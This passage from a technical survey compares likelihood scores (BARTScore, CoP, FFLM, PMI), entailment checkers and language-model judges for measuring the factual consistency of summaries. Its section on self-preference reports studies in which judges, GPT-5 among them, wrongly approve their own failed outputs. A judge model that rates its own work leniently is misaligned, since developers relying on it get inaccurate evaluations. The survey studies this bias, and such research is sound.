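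$$\text{CoP} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y, x, y_{<t})\big]$$

where the second probability comes from a model that has both the summary $y$ and the document $x$ in its input. Scores are usually negative, and a score near zero suggests consistency.

CoP may subtract very little from BARTScore. A model that copied its prefix perfectly would give every token a probability of 1 in the second run. The second term would then be zero, and CoP would equal BARTScore. CoP would also rank summaries in the same order as BARTScore if the second term were the same for all of them.

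Summaries C and D, the accurate and inaccurate accounts of the Eastbrook vote, had mean log-probabilities of −1.8 and −1.5 given the document. With each summary as its own prefix, these might rise to −0.10 and −0.05 if the model copies well. CoP is then −1.70 for C and −1.45 for D, so the inaccurate summary still scores higher. "Baths" is hard to predict from the article and easy to copy from the prefix, which is the pattern CoP uses as a sign of error.

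She and colleagues' results on QAGS-CNN suggest that the second term is nearly constant for some models but not for others:

| Scoring model | Likelihood | CoP |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.714 | 0.730 |
| PEGASUS | 0.721 | 0.740 |
| BRIO | 0.560 | 0.660 |
| T5 | 0.438 | 0.693 |

CoP agrees with the ratings only slightly better than likelihood does for BART and PEGASUS, but much better for T5 and BRIO, a summariser trained to rank candidate summaries. T5 and BRIO may assign low probability to some wording even when the input contains a copy of it. If so, subtracting that effect would remove a penalty on form and keep the evidence about content. This would suit a consistency score better than subtracting the whole prior.

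CoP also did better than likelihood at finding individual errors. On the word-level annotations that Maynez and colleagues collected for XSum summaries, CoP's average F1 score was 63.5, compared with 58.9 for BART's likelihood. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. Training a small set of extra input vectors on 300 labelled summaries raised CoP's score to 66.2.

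Jia and colleagues report the Pearson correlation with human consistency ratings for each of the three corrections with BART. By their formula, the HaRiM row uses the penalty without the likelihood.

| Score | FRANK, CNN/DM | QAGS-CNN | *SummEval* | FRANK, XSum | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.561 | 0.673 | 0.249 | 0.174 | 0.080 |
| CoCo, sentence masks | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.394 | 0.163 | 0.165 |
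| HaRiM | 0.610 | 0.674 | 0.427 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| CoP | 0.561 | 0.730 | 0.236 | 0.228 | 0.266 |

On *SummEval*, the two scores that use logarithms (likelihood and CoP) perform far worse than the two that use probabilities (CoCo and HaRiM). CoCo and HaRiM may therefore do well there because they use probabilities instead of logarithms, not because they remove the prior.

The size of CoP's gain also depends on which baseline score is used. On QAGS-XSUM, She et al. report 0.227 for likelihood and Jia et al. report 0.080, while both report 0.266 for CoP. The improvement is therefore about 0.04 or 0.19, and with 239 summaries, the smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

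### FFLM and its ablation

Jia and colleagues' own score, FFLM, combines three changes in probability, measured with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA:

$$\Delta_Y^{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} e^{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

$$\Delta_X^{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{p(x_i \mid y, x_{<i})} \big[\log p(x_i \mid y, x_{<i}) - \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big]$$

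$$\Delta_Y^{\text{cond}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} e^{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \big[\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y, x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The first term in FFLM is a weighted mean PMI. The second measures how much the summary helps predict the document's $n$ tokens, and the third is a weighted CoP. For comparisons with graded human ratings, FFLM weights the first two terms at 0.25 each and the third at 0.5.

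As printed, the factor $e^{p}$ gives more weight to probable tokens. A token with a probability of 0.95 gets a weight of 2.6, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets 1.05. Jia and colleagues say instead that the factor draws attention to improbable tokens, which are more often wrong. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.723 to 0.684 on QAGS-CNN and from 0.283 to 0.264 on QAGS-XSUM, so the factor helps somewhat, but not for the stated reason.

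Their ablation gives the clearest evidence on what subtracting the prior does:

| Terms used | FRANK, CNN/DM | QAGS-CNN | *SummEval* | FRANK, XSum | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, prior subtracted | 0.320 | 0.119 | 0.249 | 0.200 | 0.209 |
| Document, prior subtracted | 0.344 | 0.277 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.048 |
| Summary as prefix | 0.599 | 0.743 | 0.548 | 0.247 | 0.194 |
| First and third | 0.610 | 0.681 | 0.544 | 0.283 | 0.294 |
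| All three | 0.622 | 0.723 | 0.563 | 0.270 | 0.283 |

On QAGS-CNN, the weighted PMI had a correlation of only 0.119, far below the prefix term and even below ROUGE-2 computed against the article (0.475). On QAGS-XSUM it was slightly ahead of the prefix term, and adding the two raised the correlation to 0.294, about what one would expect from averaging two unrelated scores of that quality. The ranking also reversed between datasets when the scores were used to classify summaries. On XSumFaith, balanced accuracy was 60.5% for the weighted PMI and 53.5% for the prefix term, but on SummEval it was 64.6% and 82.9%, respectively.

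Copying probably explains much of the failure on QAGS-CNN. Copied text comes close to the maximum PMI that its prior allows. Suppose two accurate copied sentences each have a mean log-probability of −0.2 with the article, but −2.6 and −5.0 respectively without it. Their PMIs are 2.4 and 4.8. The second scores twice as high only because its words are rarer. Systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail reword little, so on their summaries PMI will often measure how rare the words are more than how well the article supports them.

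The two prior-subtracted terms also correlated less than they should, at only 0.28 to 0.45 depending on the dataset. By Bayes' rule, their unweighted totals would be identical if the model's probabilities were perfectly coherent. Dividing by different lengths explains part of the discrepancy, but the low correlation also suggests that LLaMA's estimates of PMI are rather noisy.

Jia and colleagues also analyzed errors by type, using FRANK's labels. The prior-subtracted terms did best on the group combining ungrammatical sentences and information that is not in the article. The prefix term did best on wrong names and verbs in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries and on faulty links between statements in the XSum summaries. This fits the idea that PMI is most useful against invented content. It is much less useful when the article itself makes the wrong word more probable.

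The ablation doesn't include plain likelihood under LLaMA. The paper's only likelihood baseline uses BART, a different model trained on different data. LLaMA may well copy a prefix almost perfectly, in which case the prefix term is close to plain likelihood and the best part of FFLM contains hardly any correction. HaRiM depends mostly on $p$, so its results with LLaMA, 0.686 on QAGS-CNN and 0.091 on QAGS-XSUM, may be a rough stand-in for likelihood. CoP with LLaMA reached 0.743 and 0.190, which is slight evidence that the prefix term does correct for something. But HaRiM does not use logarithms, and dropping them from FFLM lowered its own result on QAGS-XSUM from 0.283 to 0.115, so the change of scale could account for the whole gap. Reporting LLaMA's mean log-likelihood would settle this with almost no extra computation, because FFLM already calculates it.

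### Random documents and hidden states

Recent methods mostly target answers that a model writes from retrieved documents, but their ideas carry over to summaries. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) replaces the retrieved documents with random ones. This avoids both an empty input and a damaged one, and is closer to the definition of the prior, which is an average over all possible documents. One random document is a very small sample of that average, so a PMI score would be better if it averaged the probabilities over several.

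LUMINA then compares the probabilities of all possible next words at each position, not only the probability of the word that follows. Its distance measure accounts for word similarity, so moving probability from "close" to "shut" should count as a smaller change than moving it from "close" to "petition". That should reduce the problem of competing wordings. A second measure tracks how late in the network the prediction settles, and Yeh and colleagues take late settling as a sign that the model is using its internal knowledge. The hallucination score rises the later the prediction settles and falls as the distance grows. On HalluRAG, a question-answering benchmark, the area under the ROC curve was above 0.9 with four open-weight models.

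Neither measure depends on the word written at that position. After "Eastbrook council voted to", the news item makes "close" very likely and a random article does not, so the distance is large whether the summary continues with "close" or "keep". A wrong word can affect only the scores of the words after it. This insensitivity matters less in Yeh and colleagues' main experiments, where each model checks its own answers and has usually written a word to which it gave high probability. It would be a serious weakness when scoring a summary the model did not write.

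Documents can also influence a word indirectly, through the words before it. Once a summary has mentioned "a £2 million repair bill", the article does little to make a later reference to "the cost" more likely, although it supports that reference. This lowers the PMI of later tokens in a summary. CORTEX, a classifier by Furumai and colleagues, accounts for this effect by computing how much the documents change each token's representation and subtracting the changes in the preceding tokens, weighted by the model's attention to them. The classifier receives both the original change and the remainder, which is meant to reduce false alarms on indirectly supported words.

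*TPA* (2025) divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the retrieved text, the words already written and the model's feedforward layers. It then groups the results by part of speech and passes them to a detector. A low contribution from the retrieved text might be normal for a preposition but suspicious for a number, and a single subtraction can't represent that difference.

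### When subtraction helps

A score can also subtract only part of the prior. Let $L$ be a summary's mean log-likelihood and $B$ its mean prior, and consider the score $L - \lambda B$. Plain likelihood has $\lambda = 0$ and PMI has $\lambda = 1$. Let $r_L$ and $r_B$ be the correlations of $L$ and $B$ with the human ratings, $\rho$ the correlation between $L$ and $B$, and $s_L$ and $s_B$ their standard deviations. The value of $\lambda$ that agrees best with the ratings is

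$$\lambda^* = \frac{s_L}{s_B} \cdot \frac{\rho\, r_L - r_B}{r_L - \rho\, r_B}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Subtracting some of the prior therefore helps only if

$$r_B < \rho\, r_L$$

In other words, the prior must agree with the ratings less than one would expect from its overlap with the likelihood. Two invented cases show how differently this can turn out:

| | Mostly copied summaries | Mostly reworded summaries |
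|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and ratings, $r_L$ | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Prior and ratings, $r_B$ | 0.20 | 0 |
| Likelihood and prior, $\rho$ | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of prior relative to likelihood, $s_B / s_L$ | 2 | 1 |
| PMI and ratings | 0.14 | 0.24 |

In copied summaries, the article makes even rare words predictable, so the likelihood hardly depends on the prior. Subtracting the prior then adds variation unrelated to consistency. It also removes the prior's own modest signal, since clumsy summaries are more often wrong. In reworded summaries, much of the variation in likelihood comes from the prior, so subtracting it makes the likelihood's weak relation to consistency easier to detect. LLaMA's weighted PMI results, 0.119 on QAGS-CNN and 0.209 on QAGS-XSUM, fit this pattern, but nobody has published the other correlations needed to confirm the explanation.

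The FIB results point the same way, with PMI better on summarisers' own errors in XSum and likelihood better on artificial ones.

Subtraction should help most when ordinary text is more likely to be labelled inconsistent, because $r_B$ is then negative. Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*. They scored each chatbot reply by its log-probability given the document and the conversation, minus its log-probability given the conversation alone. On a benchmark of 11,059 replies, the area under the ROC curve was 0.907, while no rival metric exceeded 0.804. Leaving the conversation out of both terms lowered the area to 0.861, so a more relevant prior worked better.

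Much of this success may come from the labels. Only 23% of the replies counted as faithful, and the rest included generic ones, such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic", which have a high prior probability that the document barely raises. Under the definition of factual consistency used for summaries, a vague reply that states nothing new is not an error. Nandwani and colleagues did not test plain likelihood, so how much their method improves on it is unknown.

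*Counterfactual Debiasing for Generating Factually Consistent Text Summaries* (Dong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies partial subtraction while generating a summary. At each step, the method subtracts up to the full probability the model assigns without the important parts of the document, and it subtracts more when a trained predictor indicates a likely inconsistency. On CNN/Daily Mail, the FactCC score rose from 39.4 to 43.5 and ROUGE-L fell from 40.5 to 39.9. Results on XSum were mixed. FactCC fell from 25.3 to 24.4, but QAFactEval, which combines question answering with entailment, rose from 41.5 to 43.2.

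Scoring finished summaries would require estimating $\lambda$ from labelled examples of the same kind, and a value that suits CNN/Daily Mail could make the scores worse on XSum. No value of $\lambda$ helps when the right and wrong summaries have equal priors, as they would if "Frankie Franz" and "Martin Montoya" were equally improbable without the article.

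## Entailment checkers and language-model judges as alternatives

Even with the prior removed, a likelihood score only measures how strongly a document and a summary are associated. Two other methods test whether the document supports the summary. An entailment checker is a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another. A prompted judge is a general language model given the document, the summary and an instruction to rate consistency. Neither adds up the probabilities of the summary's words, so fluent wording does not automatically raise the score, though either may have learned to favour it.

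### How a checker scores a claim

A checker takes a passage and a claim, and divides its probability among three labels: the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The simplest version of SummaC, the checker from Laban and colleagues, compares each summary sentence with every document sentence and keeps the best match. For document sentences $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and summary sentences $y_1, \dots, y_k$, the score is

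$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \max_{i}\; p(\text{entailed} \mid x_i, y_j)$$

This method can give a low score to a summary that combines information from several source sentences. Summary A said that Eastbrook would lose its pool in March because the council could not pay for repairs. The closure is in the item's first sentence and the cost of repairs is in the second. A checker might give A an entailment probability of 0.35 against the first, 0.20 against the second and 0.93 against both together (the numbers are invented). Longer passages help with such summaries. Averaging can also hide an error, as it does in likelihood scores. Three summary sentences with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 have a mean of 0.65, although one of them is almost certainly unsupported.

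The result also depends on which label's probability is used as the score. Suppose a summary adds that the pool opened in 1974, and the checker gives 0.03 to entailment, 0.95 to neutral and 0.02 to contradiction. The low entailment probability correctly flags the addition. But Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, describe a SummaC baseline that uses one minus the probability of contradiction. That baseline would give the same sentence 0.98 and would fail to flag many other invented details.

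*Faithful by Design* (2026) uses entailment to evaluate 1,800 clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It treats the trial record as the passage and each summary sentence as a claim, and reports the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

An unusual synonym lowers a checker's score only if the classifier misreads it, which may be why synonyms barely changed MiniCheck's scores in Mujahid and colleagues' test.

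### Judging a summary and predicting it

The same language model can serve as a likelihood scorer or as a judge. The difference is in which probability becomes the score:

| Method | Input | Probability used |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Document | Each token of the summary |
| GPTScore | Instruction and document | Each token of the summary |
| Entailment checker | Passage and claim | The label "entailed" |
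| Prompted judge | Instruction, document and summary | The verdict, such as "yes" or "4" |

GPTScore is a likelihood metric, although its prompt makes it easy to mistake for a judge. Gao and colleagues explain that the prompt describes the task and the quality to be assessed, and that the score is the probability of generating the text. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) also groups it with BARTScore. An instruction to write a consistent summary may change the language prior, but the prior does not depend on the document, so a familiar sentence keeps its advantage.

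A judge instead takes the summary as input and predicts a verdict. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) use a judge whose next token should be a rating from 1 to 5. They rescale the probabilities of those five tokens to sum to 1, calculate the expected rating and round it. If the probabilities are 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, the expected rating is 4.15 and the score is 4.

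Bayes' rule shows why this could remove the reward for fluency. Let $V = 1$ mean that the document supports the summary and $V = 0$ that it does not. The odds of a favourable verdict should be

$$\frac{p(V=1 \mid x, y)}{p(V=0 \mid x, y)} = \frac{p(V=1 \mid x)}{p(V=0 \mid x)} \times \frac{p(y \mid x, V=1)}{p(y \mid x, V=0)}$$

If a rare phrase is 50 times less probable than the usual one in both supported and unsupported summaries, the factor of 50 cancels.

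The effect of wording does not cancel if wording and accuracy are correlated in the judge's training text. Suppose clumsy wording appears in 10% of supported summaries and 30% of unsupported ones. A judge that gives a summary a 75% chance of being supported should lower that to 50% once it accounts for clumsy wording. This adjustment is sensible for an uncertain judge, but it penalises an accurate summary for its style. How much fluency influences a judge therefore has to be measured, and the influence should shrink as the judge gets better at checking the facts.

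### Results with a likelihood baseline

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek's *OPENLGAUGE* (2025) reports results for BARTScore, checkers and judges on the two QAGS datasets. In their own method, five open-weight models each mark errors in the summary, explain them and give an overall rating. The five ratings are averaged, and a sixth model merges the explanations. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of consistency.

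| Method | Type | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Word overlap | 0.459 | 0.097 |
| BARTScore | Likelihood | 0.732 | 0.175 |
| FactCC | Trained checker | 0.416 | 0.297 |
| UniEval | Model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about quality | 0.682 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Judge | 0.275 | 0.218 |
| GPT-3.5 | Judge | 0.454 | 0.279 |
| GPT-4 | Judge | 0.735 | 0.541 |
| OpeNLGauge | Five judges | 0.738 | 0.630 |

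BARTScore matches GPT-4 on QAGS-CNN, where copying and clumsy sentences both help to predict the ratings. On QAGS-XSUM, whose summaries are fluent and heavily reworded, GPT-4's correlation is three times as high as BARTScore's. We would expect this pattern if judges check the content and likelihood depends on surface properties. But prompting a model to act as a judge is not enough to ensure good results, since Llama 3.1 8B did worse than ROUGE-2 on QAGS-CNN. Kartáč and colleagues warn that proprietary models may have seen test data in training, and the QAGS ratings have been public since 2020.

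These summaries come from older systems. No published study seems to compare likelihood, a trained checker and a prompted judge on human-labelled summaries from current models. The closest recent studies either leave out likelihood or use summaries from older systems.

Haldar and colleagues tested 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as judges on 320 of the *SummEval* summaries. They measured each model's agreement with the median expert rating using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For consistency, alpha was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen. For fluency it was negative, at −0.42 and −0.11. They suggest that the judges may have penalised the dataset's lower-case text because the fluency prompt included having no formatting problems as a criterion.

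They also trained simple classifiers to predict the expert ratings from the judges' internal activations, using a few dozen features for each quality. For consistency, this raised Qwen's agreement with the experts to 0.69 but lowered Gemma's to 0.56. Qwen's activations therefore seem to contain information about consistency that its rating does not reflect. However, the training and test data included summaries of the same articles and from the same systems, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the articles or systems instead.

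*Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with those of an annotator who labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' answers. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. If Qwen's errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one sentence in 41% to 54% of five-sentence summaries.

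Other results suggest caution in using these methods on unfamiliar material. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found that simple word overlap beat most trained metrics on data unlike their training data, and the best correlation with human judgement was 0.67. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) collected more than 94,000 verdicts from nine small judges comparing human and machine summaries. The judges struggled even when the two summaries had little overlap.

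Better generators may also make errors that are harder to judge. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass particular tests. Of the tests that GPT-5's programs failed, 65% involved programs on which the judges' average accuracy was below 70%. The figure was 19% for Gemma 3 4B, which is much weaker at programming. If the same pattern holds for summaries, results on older systems will overstate how well judges detect current models' errors.

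### Edits that should not change the score

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace tested checkers and a GPT-4o-mini judge more directly. They started with inconsistent summaries that people had corrected with small edits, then had GPT-4 reword the summaries without changing their meaning. A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score and barely change its score after the rewording. Only the judge did both reliably. SummaC and two metrics trained for the task, UniEval and AlignScore, were overly sensitive to harmless edits.

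MiniCheck tolerates synonyms, but it often gave a lower score to rewordings that added negation without changing the meaning. In one such rewording, "mistakenly believed" became "did not realize", with a second "not" later in the sentence.

They also added phrases with no factual content. Appending "the document discusses", or a sentence stating that the summary agreed with the document, typically raised SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the errors did. In one example, chosen because the increase was large, AlignScore rose from 0.33 to 0.76. The phrase must have changed how the model scored the original claim, because averaging 0.33 with a perfect score of 1 for an added sentence would give only 0.67. These checkers' scores therefore depend partly on wording that has nothing to do with whether the document supports the summary, although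 they don't favor fluency in the way likelihood does ("the document discusses" isn't a complete sentence). Many also rely on word overlap with the document.

The judge was hardly affected by these phrases, but it partly rated factuality instead of consistency. Ramprasad and Wallace took claims from Wikipedia and altered both the claims and the articles, so that some articles supported something false. With the original articles, the judge scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. This rose to 3.1% when the article was false and the unsupported summary was true. Rating factuality brings back the part of the language prior that reflects how plausible a claim is, though the effect on rankings was small.

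### Likelihood bias in judges

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether judges overrate text that is probable under a language model. For each text, they put the judge's rating and the human rating on the same scale and subtracted the human rating from the judge's. They calculated the Spearman correlation between this difference and the text's log-likelihood given the input, and called it BiasScore. A positive BiasScore means the judge tends to overrate likely texts and underrate unlikely ones.

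The experiments used 2,846 texts generated from structured data and 4,221 grammatical corrections, but no summaries. The judges were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B. The table gives the results for the texts generated from data, before and after an attempt to reduce the bias.

| Criterion | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
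| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Ohi and colleagues conclude that the bias is stronger for criteria that depend on the input than for those about the text alone. The pattern is approximate, since GPT-3.5 had the same BiasScore for text structure as for correctness, the criterion closest to factual consistency.

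The size of these figures is easier to interpret with a formula. If likelihood $L$, the judge's ratings $m$ and the human ratings $h$ all have the same spread, the Pearson version of BiasScore is

$$\frac{r_{Lm} - r_{Lh}}{\sqrt{2(1 - r_{mh})}}$$

GPT-3.5's correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with the human ratings. Given that correlation, its BiasScore of 0.36 implies that its ratings' correlation with likelihood was about 0.38 higher than that of the human ratings. For comparison, likelihood itself would have a BiasScore of 0.55 if it correlated with the human ratings at 0.4. By this rough measure, GPT-3.5 had much of the bias toward likely text that a judge is supposed to avoid.

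Some of the apparent bias may come from noise in the human ratings, which weakens their correlation with likelihood. Even a perfect judge would have a BiasScore of 0.13 if likelihood correlated with true quality at 0.4 and the human ratings had a reliability of 0.6. Noise at that level could explain much of Llama's result but less of GPT-3.5's.

To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues gave the judge eight examples in the prompt where its error had tracked likelihood especially closely, each with the correct human rating. This worked better for Llama than for GPT-3.5. They warn that the method may not suit summarization, because eight long documents take up a lot of space in the prompt. *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) corrects some judges with the probability from a pretrained model, an approach close to subtracting the prior. It reports large gains on adversarial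 tests and little change on ordinary ones.

### Self-preference and perplexity

A judge that overrates likely text should also overrate its own output, since a model usually writes text it finds probable. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this using 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two chatbot responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other response. GPT-4's responses won 88% of these comparisons, so its losses may often have been close, and noise in the human votes could explain part of the gap.

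Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did. Whether the judge had written one of the responses made little difference for most models. They conclude that self-preference is mainly a preference for familiar text.

Pombal and colleagues' study of newer judges suggests that familiarity is not the whole explanation. Their judges decided whether an output met a specific requirement, a yes-or-no question similar to "does the document support this claim?". On the programming benchmark, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failed tests, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. The difference remained large on tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed.

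They also sorted outputs into four groups by perplexity and looked for self-preference within each group. In the lowest-perplexity group, judges wrongly approved their own outputs 1.48 times as often as other models' on the programming benchmark (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61). The ratio was 1.03 on a medical benchmark and 0.94 on an instruction-following benchmark, where the interval included 1. Self-preference on the programming task therefore remained after a rough control for perplexity. But each group covers a wide range of perplexity, and a judge's own outputs may still have had the lowest perplexity within it. Whether the judge recognised its own output made a clearer difference. On the programming benchmark, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not.

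In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter judge chose between answers in Chinese and English. Its preference correlated only weakly with the difference in log-perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4), so perplexity explained roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

None of these tests measures whether current judges overrate fluent summaries that contain factual errors, but *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, reports that judges may reward fluency despite factual errors and are unreliable at finding hallucinations in clinical summaries. A direct test would take human-labelled summaries from current models, estimate each summary's probability without the source document, and check whether the judge's errors correlate with that probability.

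### Remaining uses of likelihood

Likelihood scoring needs no labelled errors and takes much less computation than using several judges. BARTScore takes one pass through a fairly small model. OpeNLGauge runs five judges with between 27 and 123 billion parameters, plus a 70-billion-parameter model to merge their explanations. Kartáč and colleagues did, however, run compressed versions of these models on two graphics processors.

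Likelihood also gives a value for every token, which can help locate the start of an unsupported passage. This advantage has shrunk because language-model judges can now mark and explain errors, though they may mark the wrong words.

Researchers are still trying to improve likelihood as a score. *ContrastScore* compares a stronger model's probability for each token with a scaled-down probability from a weaker one:

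$$\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \left| p_{\text{strong}}(y_t) - \gamma\, p_{\text{weak}}(y_t) \right|$$

On *SummEval*, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with a 0.5-billion-parameter one outperformed a single 7-billion-parameter model by 5.2%. The method reduced likelihood bias but can't remove it entirely. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a stock word that both models give a probability of 0.9 still contributes $\log 0.81$, a very high score for a token.

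Token probabilities seem more promising as one input to a classifier, which can learn how much weight to give them. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) records the probability of each token at every layer of a small model and averages it over the summary. A logistic regression combines these averages with the share of the model's attention that goes to the document rather than to the words already written, and predicts whether the summary contains a hallucination. Models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters achieved reasonable results on text from much larger models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

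*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) also combines several measures, and the combined score agreed with human ratings better than the separate measures did. But the probability it uses is the judge's confidence in its verdict, not the likelihood of the summary.

In practice, likelihood scoring usually requires an open-weight model, even when a stronger closed model is available as a judge. A judge needs only the probability of a token it is about to generate, while a likelihood score needs the probability of every token in a supplied text. Wataoka and colleagues could calculate GPT-4's preference from the probabilities of its answers "A" and "B", but could not obtain its perplexity for the responses it was comparing. Ohi and colleagues had the same difficulty with GPT-3.5 and used Llama 2's likelihoods instead. Pombal and colleagues' perplexity results cover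 their nine open-weight judges but not GPT-5 or the two Claude 4.5 models.
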